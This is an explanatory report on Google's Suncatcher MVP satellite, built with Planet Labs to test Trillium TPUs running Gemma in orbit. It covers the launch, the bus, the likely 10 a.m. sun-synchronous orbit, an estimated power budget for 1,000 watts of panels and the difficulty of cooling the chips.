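# The design of Google's Suncatcher MVP satellite, built with Planet Labs

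## What Google launched and why

Suncatcher MVP is a prototype satellite, about the size of a refrigerator, that Google built with Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites photograph the Earth. It went into orbit on 1 October 2026 to test whether the chips that run AI in Google's data centers also work in space. It carries four of these chips and solar panels that supply about 1,000 watts.

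Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reports that a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launched the satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission carrying many customers' satellites. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) describes the next steps and quotes Travis Beals, the Google senior director who leads the project. Planet will get the spacecraft running, and then Google will switch on the chips. They will run a version of Gemma, one of Google's language models, to answer simple queries in sessions that heat limits to 15 minutes. Google hopes to keep this going for a year. Google will use these queries to test how the chips cope with "the physical stress of spaceflight and the radiation and thermal extremes of space".

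The first month went to plan, as far as Google has reported. Within about a day of the launch, the company had contacted the satellite and said it was operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). The first result from the chips came on 30 October. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, announced that the team had reached its "Hello World" milestone that week. (Programmers traditionally have a new system print those two words first to show that it works.) Beals called it the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit". This is a fairly narrow first, because the startup Starcloud had launched a spacecraft with an Nvidia H100, a rival data center chip, in November 2025, and NPR notes that it also ran a version of Google's AI from space.

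### The chips and what they run

A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, often several billion of them. To produce each piece of an answer, the computer converts the text so far into numbers, multiplies those by the parameters, which are arranged in large grids, and adds up the results. An ordinary processor can do this, but much of its circuitry is there for other kinds of work. Google's designers gave up most of that flexibility and filled the TPU with multipliers.

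The four chips on the MVP are Trillium TPUs, according to Quintet (2026), in *Google Launches Project Suncatcher AI Satellite With SpaceX*. Google already uses TPUs in its data centers, where the air is cool, the atmosphere blocks most radiation from space and nothing shakes. The chips need a test flight because they were not designed for orbit. Flying a processor built specially for space would have shown little about whether Google can send up the hardware it already makes in bulk.

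Answering a query with a trained model is called inference. During training, a computer works through a vast amount of text and gradually adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts well. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, with all of them exchanging results throughout. Inference with a small model needs only one or a few chips, and each query is independent, so a fault usually spoils one answer and the operator can run the query again. Inference is therefore the natural workload for a satellite with four chips and no neighboring satellites.

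Gemma is an open-weight model, meaning that Google publishes its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own machine. Users of Google's flagship Gemini models instead send queries to Google's servers and cannot access the weights. Open-weight is a weaker condition than fully open-source, since a developer can release the weights and keep the training data private.

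### Why anyone would put AI chips in orbit

The main reason for the project is electricity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that demand for AI services exceeded supply, and he expected the company to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects that year, more than six times the 2022 figure, NPR reports. Much of such spending goes into data centers, which need power, water and land. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the backlash against data centers from local residents and politicians.

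A satellite in the right orbit is almost never in the Earth's shadow, and Google says its solar panels can produce up to eight times as much energy as panels on the ground. A rough calculation shows how the advantage could be that large. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces it. Manufacturers rate panels under 1,000 watts per square meter, roughly what reaches the ground at noon under a clear sky, so a panel in permanent sunlight in orbit averages about 136 percent of its rated output. A panel on the ground loses output to night, cloud and low sun, and may average only 17 percent over a year, one-eighth as much. The advantage depends on where the ground panel is. At a good desert site, where a panel averages 25 percent, it falls to about 5.4 times, which is still large.

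Steady sunlight also reduces the need for batteries. A solar-powered data center on Earth needs them, or another power source, to run through the night. SiliconANGLE's *Google to launch satellites equipped with its TPU AI chips in 2027* (2025) lists avoiding batteries among the main attractions of the idea. Avoiding their weight matters more on a spacecraft than on the ground because every kilogram costs money to launch.

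Google also cites the Sun's total output. According to the project's announcement, as relayed by PPC Land, the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production, and Beals told NPR that every other power source people have tapped is "just a tiny fraction of a percent" beside it. This is true but has little bearing on whether the idea makes sense, because a satellite collects only the light that falls on its own panels. The more relevant figure is the eightfold gain per panel, which has to be weighed against the price of launch.

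Google has been hopeful about that price in the long run and cautious in the short run. When the company announced the project, Beals wrote that the cost of launching and operating a data center in space "could become roughly comparable" to the reported energy costs of an equivalent one on Earth, per kilowatt per year. The comparison is unusual because it counts launch and operation for the data center in space but only energy for the one on Earth. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX has cut its launch costs by 95 percent since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram, but still lists the expense of lifting large solar arrays among the main obstacles.

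### From two prototypes to three

Google announced Project Suncatcher on 4 November 2025. Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025) presented it as a moonshot, the company's word for ambitious research that may take a long time to produce results, like its earlier work on autonomous vehicles and quantum computing. The aim was a network of solar-powered satellites, equipped with TPUs and connected to one another, that could one day do machine learning on a large scale. A research paper released with the announcement covered how such satellites might fly in formation and communicate, as well as the first radiation tests of TPUs. The paper concluded only that the core concepts "are not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’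 Moonshot* (2025). It listed cooling, communication with the ground and reliability as engineering problems still to solve.

Google next planned what it called a learning mission, with two prototype satellites, built with Planet, in orbit by early 2027. The mission was meant to show how Google's models and TPUs behave in space, and to test optical inter-satellite links, laser connections that carry data from one satellite to another, so that the pair could share a machine learning task. In a television interview that month, quoted by Quartz (2026), Pichai said, "We'll send tiny racks of machines and have them in satellites, test them out". De Selding reports in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* that Planet had a research contract to build the pair on its new Owl satellite platform, with extended solar arrays.

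The MVP was not part of that plan. It is a third, simpler satellite that launched before the other two. The pair is still due to launch in 2027, although accounts published around the MVP's launch no longer mention early 2027, only the year.

Google's decision to add the extra satellite is hard to date. In May 2026 Quartz mentioned only two prototypes. The MVP was public by 24 September, when Google published its explainer, *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026). Three days later, *Google is launching its AI chips into space* (Udinmwen, 2026) used the name "Project Suncatcher MVP". Google must have decided well before then, because engineers had to fit out and ground-test the satellite in time for a launch on 1 October. It may even have decided before May, since the Quartz article shows only what outsiders knew at the time.

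Google does not appear to have published a reason either. The closest explanation comes from Maxwell (2026), who writes in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* that Google "reportedly accelerated its timeline" by placing its chips inside a ready-made Planet satellite. Maxwell names no source, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with what else is known. The two satellites planned for 2027 depend on a new platform and on lasers that must lock onto each other across open space. Testing whether a TPU survives in orbit requires neither. By flying the chips alone, on a spacecraft that Planet already knew how to build, Google could run that test months earlier. Xinhua reports that Google means to use the data to refine its future designs. It is unclear how much of the data can still influence the 2027 satellites, given how close their launch is.

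### What the name means

The press reports use the abbreviation MVP without spelling it out. In the software business, it stands for minimum viable product, the least that a team can build and still learn whether an idea works. A company that wants to know if people will order groceries online might start with a basic web page and one employee who does the shopping by hand, so that it can find out whether anyone orders before it pays for a warehouse.

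Beals told NPR that the satellite is "a very minimal test" to make sure that the chips can run in space. The MVP will have done what Google built it for if its four TPUs survive the launch, start up, and keep giving correct answers for some months, even if nobody uses those answers.

A working data center has to do much more. It runs day and night, and its chips, thousands of them in a large facility, pass data to each other over a fast network. A large site on the ground draws 100 megawatts or more, at least 100,000 times the MVP's power supply. When a chip fails on Earth, a technician can replace it. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that in orbit the cost and complexity of such upkeep grow "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100". To scale up, Google eventually plans to fly clusters of satellites, each with dozens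 of TPUs, that exchange data by laser, but the MVP has no other satellite to exchange data with.

For a working orbital data center to become a commercial service, customers must be willing to pay what its computing costs, when they could buy the same computing from a data center on the ground. Beals told NPR that he expected it to take more than five years for computing to become cheaper in orbit. About a month after the launch, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said an orbital data center might be as much as 100 times as expensive as one on the ground, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. She wanted to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial".

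Others in the industry disagree by a wide margin. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data center satellites, said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that forecast alongside doubts about the cost of launching the equipment from Jeff Thornburg, who runs the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems. Musk also sells launches, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat. The MVP can't settle the dispute because it measures how chips behave, while the answer depends on launch prices.

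Google has plans well beyond its minimal test. On 19 November 2026, seven weeks after the MVP launch, Beals announced an agreement with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026). The launch is planned for 2029, according to Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). In his post, Beals still calls the project a long-term moonshot.

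## The spacecraft and its orbit

### Size and main parts

NPR describes the MVP as "fridge-size", and the launch coverage gives little more detail about its size and no mass. A large American kitchen refrigerator takes up a little over one cubic meter, and a small one perhaps half that. The closest comparison for mass is Pelican, an imaging satellite that Planet (2026) puts in the 300-kilogram class. The MVP may well weigh a few hundred kilograms too, but this is a guess based on one company's product line. The MVP presumably carries no large telescope, but it does have radiators, which Beals counts among its heaviest parts.

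Engineers divide a satellite into a bus and a payload. The bus collects and stores power, points the satellite, keeps it in its orbit and communicates with the ground by radio. The payload is the equipment that carries out the mission. On most of Planet's satellites it is a telescope and a camera, and on the MVP it is four TPUs with their supporting electronics. Manufacturers use one bus design for many missions, so a customer only has to fit a payload within the bus's limits on space, mass and power.

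A satellite bus must give its payload a firm mounting, power, a data connection and a way to get rid of heat. For an imaging satellite, the data connection is the most demanding of these. Planet's fleet collects about 30 terabytes of images a day, its chief executive, Will Marshall, told Mallaby in *Data Centers In Space?*, a 2026 podcast interview. The MVP's radio can handle its traffic easily, because a language model's queries and answers are short pieces of text. Power and heat are harder to manage, because one of Google's TPU chips draws far more electricity than a typical small camera and turns nearly all of it into heat inside the satellite's body. The MVP therefore has about a kilowatt of solar panels, and pipes that carry heat from the chips to the radiators.

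Google and Planet built the spacecraft together, and NPR's photograph shows a prototype at Planet's San Francisco facility. They have divided the work between bus and payload, with Planet starting up the satellite and Google starting up the chips. This means Google doesn't have to become a satellite operator for one experiment. A bus also normally has its own flight computer, which should be able to keep the satellite pointed and report the fault if a TPU crashes.

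### Which bus the MVP uses

Planet is building the pair of satellites, due in 2027, on the Owl bus, which comes from its next line of imaging satellites. That line is to replace the SuperDoves, the small satellites Planet now uses to photograph the Earth every day, according to SpaceNews' *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*. Sharing a bus lets Planet spread the engineering cost over two programs and use what it learns from one on the other.

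Planet announced that plan in November 2025, before anyone had mentioned the MVP in public, and the coverage of the MVP does not name its bus. The bus may not be Owl, even though Planet was already adapting that design for Google's chips, because Owl seems to have been some way from regular service. According to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding*, Planet was still looking for ways to introduce the satellites sooner. Maxwell's unsourced account of a ready-made Planet satellite also suggests an older design.

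An older bus is therefore somewhat more likely, and the one used for Pelican would be an obvious candidate. If the MVP flies on Owl in 2027, its year in orbit will also test the bus that will carry the next two satellites. If it flies on an older bus, Google will learn about its chips, but Planet will still have to prove the new bus with the enlarged panels.

### Why Planet took the work

Planet won the job in a competition. In December 2025, Marshall told investors that Google had chosen the company because it had launched more than 600 satellites and had previously worked with Google on AI, de Selding reports. The coverage includes neither the contract's value nor any information on whether the MVP falls under the same contract or a later one.

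Marshall said Planet took the contract because the work closely matched Owl and because it brought the chance of "an option on a big program in the future", as SpaceNews quotes the call. He thinks that program could need thousands of satellites. Planet has a couple of hundred in orbit, so an order of that size would transform the company, which explains why it would accept a contract for two.

Marshall told Mallaby that Google and Planet first studied the economics of orbital data centers eight or nine years ago, before the contract. They compared costs on the ground and in space and found that space would become cheaper at a launch price of $200 to $300 per kilogram. The price today is about $1,000, so it would have to fall by a factor of three to five. Marshall estimates that SpaceX's much larger Starship might get there in three to five years, once it flies often enough.

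Investors had reason to discount some of this. Marshall said both companies held that orbital data centers were "just a few years away" from making economic sense, but De Selding notes that Google was more reserved and spoke of perhaps a decade. Planet's claim to be one of only two companies with experience of large constellations is also exaggerated, since Marshall named a third, the communications operator OneWeb, in the interview with Mallaby. Most of Planet's 600 satellites were Doves and SuperDoves, each about as big as a loaf of bread, so they were limited preparation for building refrigerator-sized satellites full of chips that run hot.

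Planet is moving toward larger satellites. It says its new Berlin factory will be able to build up to 60 Pelicans a year. Google's concept for a full system uses clusters of 81 satellites, so building one cluster at that rate would take 16 months. SpaceX can build satellites far faster, but it wants to run its own orbital data centers. That makes it an awkward partner for Google, even if Google is willing to buy launches from it.

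### From the launch pad to the first answer

The MVP launched on the Transporter-18 flight with 19 other Planet satellites: 18 SuperDoves and Tanager-2, which can detect methane leaks from orbit. Planet (2026) announced on 31 August that those 19 had reached Vandenberg, but did not mention the MVP. The rocket carried 130 payloads in all, according to Wall (2026) in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*.

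The Falcon 9 lifted off from Space Launch Complex 4 East at 11:32 a.m. California time on 1 October, 14 minutes later than SpaceX had planned, according to NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026). The rocket's lower stage pushes it through the atmosphere and drops away after a few minutes, and the upper stage continues into orbit. The climb takes about ten minutes and is the roughest part of the trip for the chips. On a rideshare flight, the upper stage then releases the satellites at intervals so that they do not collide. By 4:30 that afternoon, Google had announced the result in Beals's post *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026).

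A newly released satellite is usually tumbling slowly and running on its battery. It has to steady itself, unfold its panels and turn them to the Sun before the battery runs down. Its operators cannot help until it passes over one of their antennas, so first contact is a milestone. StockStory's *Planet Labs (PL) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026), citing the company's press release, reports that by the day after the launch Planet had also started commissioning the MVP, along with Tanager-2 and two of the SuperDoves.

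Commissioning is the set of checks that operators make before a satellite begins its work. They typically test the power supply, pointing and radio, and check that temperatures stay within limits. They test the payload last because a fault in the bus could damage it. Neither company has given a day-by-day account for the MVP, but Beals dated the first response from a TPU to the last week of October, so Planet's checks and Google's first tests of the chips together took no more than about four weeks. If Google counts its planned year from the launch, it had about eleven months left for the experiment.

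### How an orbit keeps pace with the Sun

Rojas reports that the MVP flies in a sun-synchronous orbit. A satellite's orbit lies in a plane that passes through the center of the Earth. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, this plane would keep the same orientation relative to the stars, and the angle of sunlight on it would change as the Earth traveled around the Sun. Within three months, a satellite that started in constant sunlight would be passing through the Earth's shadow on every orbit.

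The Earth's spin makes it bulge by about 21 kilometers at the equator, and the extra material there pulls a passing satellite slightly toward the equator. This pull slowly turns the plane of the orbit about the Earth's axis without changing its tilt, much as gravity makes a tilted spinning top swing slowly around without falling.

The speed of this turning depends on the altitude and the tilt. For a circular orbit 550 kilometers up, the plane turns eastward each day by

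−7.46° × cos(*i*),

where *i* is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. To keep pace with the Sun, the plane must make one full turn a year, or 0.986° a day. That requires cos(*i*) to be −0.132, which gives an inclination of about 97.6°. The satellite then passes close to both poles and travels slightly against the Earth's rotation. It needs no fuel to turn the plane, because the bulge does the work.

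A satellite in a Sun-synchronous orbit crosses the equator at the same local solar times on every lap and in every season, for example at 10 a.m. on one side of the Earth and 10 p.m. on the other. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the crossings come at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight nearly all the time, apart from short passes through the Earth's shadow during part of the year. Google wants this orbit for its clusters, and Marshall's case for orbital data centers also depends on it. Sun-synchronous orbits with other crossing times get less sunlight. With crossings at noon and midnight, a satellite 550 kilometers up spends more than a third of each lap in the dark.

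### The orbit the MVP probably has

Rojas, citing NPR, writes that the MVP's panels will almost never be in the shade. That would be true in a dawn-dusk orbit, but the launch time suggests the MVP is not in one.

A rocket can enter an orbital plane without much extra fuel only when the Earth's rotation has carried the launch site under that plane, so the launch time fixes the orbit's local time. The 11:32 a.m. launch (daylight time) was at about 10:30 a.m. solar time at Vandenberg. The usual path from there to a sun-synchronous orbit runs south and slightly west, which makes the local time at the equator about 20 minutes earlier, or roughly 10 a.m. for the MVP. A launch into a dawn-dusk orbit would have had to lift off near 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. solar time. A rocket can steer sideways a little during ascent, but not enough to make up the four-hour difference.

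The other satellites on the launch are consistent with this reading. SuperDoves and Tanager-2 measure sunlight reflected from the ground, so Planet would want them to pass overhead in good daylight. From a dawn-dusk orbit, they would see long shadows. Rideshare customers accept an orbit that is already set, and this one seems to have been chosen to suit the imaging satellites.

The MVP also could not have moved to a dawn-dusk orbit afterward. Shifting an orbit by four hours of local time means turning its plane by 60 degrees. Doing this directly would require a velocity change equal to the satellite's orbital speed, about 7.6 kilometers per second, and no small satellite carries nearly enough fuel for that. Tilting the orbit slightly and letting Earth's equatorial bulge turn the plane at a different rate uses less fuel, but with a tilt of one degree, the move would take about 15 months, longer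 than Google's planned mission.

In a 10 a.m. orbit at 550 kilometers, the satellite would circle the Earth every 96 minutes and spend about 34 of those minutes in shadow. It would pass through shadow about 15 times a day and need a battery at least for its own systems. Google could still test its chips in this orbit, but the MVP would probably not receive the near-constant sunlight that makes orbital data centers attractive.

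The altitude is less certain than the local time. NASA says only that the rocket delivered its payloads to low Earth orbit. Transporter flights usually release their satellites between 500 and 600 kilometers, and the time in shadow hardly changes within that range. The US military tracks satellites and publishes the orbits of most of them, so anyone who identifies the MVP in that catalog can check both figures.

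| Specification | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Four TPUs running Gemma | Stated by Planet, relayed by StockStory |
| Size | About that of a refrigerator | Press: NPR |
| Exact dimensions and mass | Not found | None |
| Satellite bus | Built by Planet with Google; model not found | Builder stated by Google: Beals |
| Solar power | About 1,000 watts | Press: Rojas |
| Lift-off | 1 October 2026, 11:32 a.m. Pacific time | Stated by NASA |
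| Type of orbit | Sun-synchronous | Press: Rojas |
| Altitude | Not found; probably 500 to 600 kilometers | Estimate from earlier Transporter flights |
| Local time of orbit | Not found; probably about 10 a.m. | Calculated from the time of lift-off |
| Planned working life | One year | Stated by Google, reported by Rojas |

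## Solar power and what 1,000 watts allows

### What the figure measures

The earliest report of the 1,000 watts seems to be Haslam (2026), *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, on the technology news site Tom's Hardware. It was published on 25 September with "1,000W of solar power" in the headline. Google had published its explainer the day before, so the number probably came from there. Rojas wrote of "a kilowatt of solar power" a month later, but this is the same figure and adds no independent evidence.

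Neither phrase makes clear what the 1,000 watts refers to. It could be the panels' peak output, when they directly face the Sun. It could also be their average output over a whole orbit, including time in the Earth's shadow, or the power that reaches the chips. Peak output is most likely, because manufacturers rate panels that way and both writers mention solar power, not power for the TPUs.

The MVP probably has a 10 a.m. orbit, in which it would get sunlight for about 62 of every 96 minutes. Panels that peak at 1,000 watts would therefore average about 650 watts over an orbit, and they would have to peak at about 1,550 watts to average 1,000. If the chips alone received 1,000 watts, the panels would need to generate roughly 1,350 watts in sunlight to run the rest of the satellite too. The calculations below treat 1,000 watts as the panels' peak output.

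### How large the panels must be

Google and Planet have not published the size of the panels, but it can be estimated. The area a panel needs is its power output divided by the strength of sunlight and by the efficiency of its cells, the share of the light that they turn into electricity. Good space-grade cells reach about 30 percent, so for the MVP the area is

1,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) ≈ 2.45 m².

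Real panels have to be larger because cells don't cover the whole surface, and they lose output as they warm up and as radiation damages them. If cells cover 90 percent of the panel and heat and radiation damage reduce output by another 15 percent, the area rises to about 3.2 square meters. One side of a satellite the size of a large refrigerator measures about 1.5 square meters, so the panels almost certainly fold out.

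Cheaper silicon cells would need more room. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) assumes 22 percent efficiency and 90 percent coverage to estimate the output of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites. With those values, the MVP would need 3.7 square meters of panel before losses to heat and wear.

By their estimates, a kilowatt is also modest for a satellite of this size. They put a Starlink v2 mini at 28 kilowatts and 575 kilograms, or 49 watts per kilogram. A OneWeb satellite supplies about 5 watts per kilogram and an Iridium satellite about 2. If the MVP weighs 300 kilograms, which is only a guess based on Planet's Pelican, it supplies about 3 watts per kilogram.

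This ratio matters for a data center because the operator pays to launch every kilogram. At a future launch price of $200 per kilogram, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that launching a kilowatt of capacity would cost $810 for each year of the satellite's life on a Starlink v2 mini and $7,500 on a OneWeb satellite. American data centers spend about $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt on electricity each year. The case for computing in orbit therefore depends on satellites with far more power for their weight than the MVP seems to have.

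### A power budget for four chips

The solar panels power the whole satellite, so the TPUs can use only what the other systems don't need. Google doesn't appear to have published the power draw of a Trillium chip, so it has to be estimated. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that the TPU v4, an older chip, drew up to 192 watts in use. Trillium can do about 3.3 times as many calculations per second. If newer manufacturing has doubled the calculations per watt, Trillium would draw about 320 watts at full load. The budget below assumes 300 watts per chip, with a range of 200 to 400.

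The other entries are rougher estimates. In Google's radiation tests, the host, an ordinary computer that sends data to the TPUs and collects their results, was a server with AMD processors. Such a server can draw several hundred watts, but engineers with limited power would probably choose a smaller one or run it more slowly. The figures for pointing, radio and heaters are assumptions based on what satellites of this class usually need.

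| Part of the satellite | Low (W) | Middle (W) | High (W) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four TPUs at full load | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | Scaled from TPU v4; no Trillium figure found |
| Host computer | 100 | 150 | 300 | Assumed; model not found |
| Losses in converting voltages | 90 | 135 | 190 | Assumed at 10 percent of chips and host |
| Flight computer and pointing | 30 | 40 | 80 | Assumed |
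| Radio | 10 | 20 | 40 | Assumed |
| Heaters | 0 | 25 | 60 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **1,030** | **1,570** | **2,270** | Calculated |

On these figures, 1,000 watts of panels cannot run all four chips at full load, since even the low estimate is slightly over that. The panels could support two chips at full load or all four at half load, either of which would lower the middle estimate of total power to about 915 watts. Half load may be enough for much of the mission, because a chip processing one simple query at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and draws less power while it waits.

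A battery can store energy while the chips are off and use it to run them for short sessions, so the panels limit the energy the satellite can use per orbit more strictly than the power it can draw at any moment. In the probable orbit, the panels would collect about 1,030 watt-hours per lap (a watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour). The satellite might need 130 watts with the chips off, or about 210 watt-hours per lap. A 15-minute session at the middle estimate would add 360 watt-hours, for a total of 570.

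Even with the high estimate, the satellite could therefore run one full-load session per lap. With the middle estimate, the panels would provide enough energy for about half an hour of computing per lap after some battery losses, about twice the 15 minutes that heat allows. During a 15-minute session in sunlight, the battery would have to supply the missing 570 watts, or about 140 watt-hours in all, which is well within the capacity of a few kilograms of lithium-ion cells.

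If the 1,000 watts are an orbit average, the peak of 1,550 watts would almost cover the middle estimate without the battery. The low estimate for the chips would then fit easily, but the high one still would not.

### Sunlight, shadow and batteries

Google's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) accurately describes an orbit with nearly continuous power as "reducing the need for batteries". NPR overstates this by writing that near-constant sunlight "eliminates" the need for heavy batteries or backup power, and Rojas repeats the claim. Any satellite needs a battery until its panels face the Sun after launch, and again if it later loses its pointing. Even a dawn-dusk orbit passes through shadow for part of the year.

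This eclipse season happens because the Earth's axis is tilted. A dawn-dusk orbit faces the Sun almost squarely around the equinoxes, but its plane is tilted about 8 degrees away from the poles, and over the year the Sun moves 23 degrees north and south of the equator. The two angles partly cancel at one solstice but add up to about 31 degrees at the other, when the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow near one of the poles. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, the satellite starts to enter shadow once the combined angle exceeds 23 degrees. The season lasts about 100 days, and at its peak the satellite spends about 22 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in shadow.

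Over a full year, a satellite in this orbit still gets sunlight about 95 percent of the time. Its operator could switch off the chips in shadow and lose 5 percent of the computing time, or add a battery to keep them running. For each kilowatt of load, that battery would have to deliver at most 0.37 kilowatt-hours per pass through shadow. A solar-powered data center on the ground needs 14 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more if the next day is cloudy. The smaller battery requirement explains why Google wants a dawn-dusk orbit for its clusters. *Space AI Infrastructure*, an October 2026 paper on computing services in orbit, also places its data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit and counts abundant solar energy among the main advantages of space.

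In its likely orbit, the MVP would enter Earth's shadow about 5,500 times a year. Lithium-ion cells wear out faster when they discharge deeply, so engineers often use only about 30 percent of a battery's capacity when it must last thousands of cycles. To supply 130 watts through each 34-minute shadow pass, the satellite would need about 250 watt-hours of capacity, or less than 2 kilograms of cells. Running four chips at full load through the same shadow would take about 3,000 watt-hours of capacity, or some 20 kilograms of cells.

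Google can avoid most of that weight by running the chips in sunlight and leaving them off in the dark, but it then has to schedule queries around the orbit and the battery's charge. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that software for orbital computing must generally allow for an energy supply that changes over time. Data centers on the grid rarely have to do this. Scheduling should be simple for the MVP because nobody is waiting for the answers.

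### Where "up to eight times" comes from

In the same 2025 paper that gives the Starlink estimates, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that panels in certain orbits receive up to eight times more solar energy per year than a panel "located on Earth at mid-latitude". They cite the National Solar Radiation Data Base, an American record of how much sunlight reaches the ground. In the post that announced the paper, Beals shortened the comparison to "up to 8 times more productive than on earth", omitting the latitude.

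The advantage of sunlight in orbit depends on the site on the ground, so "up to eight times" is a fair figure for a middling site but not really an upper limit. One square meter facing the Sun in unbroken sunlight above the atmosphere receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours a year. An eighth of that is 1,490, roughly what a square meter of level ground receives in the northern United States. The advantage is smaller in a desert, but in much of Germany, where the ground receives about 1,100, it would be almost elevenfold.

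Google's comparison also assumes that the satellite is always in sunlight. The eclipse season lowers the figure to about 7.6 for a dawn-dusk orbit. The MVP would be in sunlight for about 65 percent of each orbit, which lowers the figure to about 5.2. That is still a large gain, but it is about a third less energy than in Google's comparison. The comparison also leaves out the price of the panels, and space-grade cells cost far more per square meter than the silicon panels in a solar farm.

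### Against a rack and a data center

The MVP's supply of 1,000 watts is about what a microwave oven uses. An ordinary rack, the tall cabinet that holds servers in a data center, draws roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts, and the densest AI racks draw more than 100. The satellite could therefore power a tenth to a fifth of an ordinary rack, or less than a hundredth of one of the densest AI racks.

The MVP's overhead is also high relative to its computing. Data center operators measure overhead by dividing a site's total power by the power that reaches its computers, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite ratios between 1.09 and 1.4 for American sites. Under the middle budget, with one 15-minute session per orbit, the MVP's ratio is about 1.7 because the satellite still needs power for pointing, heating and communication with the ground during the other 81 minutes. Longer sessions would lower the ratio.

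A 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as 100,000 MVPs, but Google would need far fewer of its eventual satellites, which would carry dozens of TPUs each. At the middle estimate, 36 chips and their share of the satellite's other systems would draw about 14 kilowatts, half of what a Starlink v2 mini is thought to generate. About 7,000 such satellites, or nearly 90 of Google's 81-satellite clusters, would supply 100 megawatts. That is in line with the thousands of satellites that Planet's chief executive hopes to build.

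## Heat and the 15-minute limit

Nearly all the power the MVP's chips draw turns into heat. The solar panels could probably power about half an hour of computing per orbit, but Google plans sessions of only about 15 minutes because the satellite cannot shed the heat any faster.

### Why a cold vacuum makes cooling hard

Computers are hard to cool in space, even though deep space is only about 3 °C above absolute zero. A hot object can cool only by passing its heat to something else. On Earth, the air around it warms, rises and makes way for cooler air, and a fan speeds this up. A satellite has no air around it to carry heat away. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason, since there is almost no air in the gap between its walls.

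On the ground, a small flow of air or water is enough to cool computers. A fan that moves about 80 liters of air a second can remove 1,000 watts if the air warms by 10 °C. Water that warms by the same amount can remove that heat at 1.4 liters a minute. In slides about its data centers, Google (2025) describes pumps that send a liquid such as water to the racks, where it picks up heat as it flows through a copper-finned plate on top of each chip. By 2024, the company was cooling about 1 gigawatt of equipment this way. The heat ends up in the air outside the building.

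A satellite can pump liquid too, but that only moves heat from one part of the spacecraft to another. Boiling water and venting the steam would remove the heat, as some crewed spacecraft have done for short periods, but at 1,000 watts the satellite would lose about 36 kilograms of water a day. On a year-long mission, the satellite therefore has to shed nearly all its heat as infrared radiation, the invisible light that every warm object gives off. The radio carries away only a few watts.

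Brandon Lucia, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told NPR that using more power for computing means "dumping more heat into the confined environment inside of the satellite". The solar panels also get hot, since they convert less than a third of the sunlight into electricity, but they stick out into space and can radiate from both faces. The chips sit inside the body, close to a battery that wears out faster when warm. Their heat has to travel some distance to reach a surface that can radiate it.

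### From the chip to the radiator

Google's explainer calls cooling the chips "a crucial research challenge", and the MVP uses heat pipes and radiators to do it. 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026), a Chinese news story, describes the same system, in which pipes carry the heat to radiators that release it into space. Google does not appear to have published the radiators' size, the fluid in the pipes or the allowable temperatures.

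The heat first has to get out of the chip. Two metal surfaces that look flat touch at only a few points, and on Earth the air in the gaps between them carries some of the heat across. In a vacuum those gaps insulate, so engineers fill them with a soft, heat-conducting paste or pad called a thermal interface material. Some temperature difference always remains across this material. If 300 watts pass through a layer of fairly good paste 0.1 millimeters thick and 25 square centimeters in area, one side will be about 2.4 °C hotter than the other.

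Solid metal is harder to use for the next stretch, which carries heat from the chip to the outside of the satellite. A copper bar carrying 300 watts over half a meter with a temperature drop of only 10 °C would have to be about 19 centimeters wide and 19 centimeters thick, and would weigh nearly 170 kilograms.

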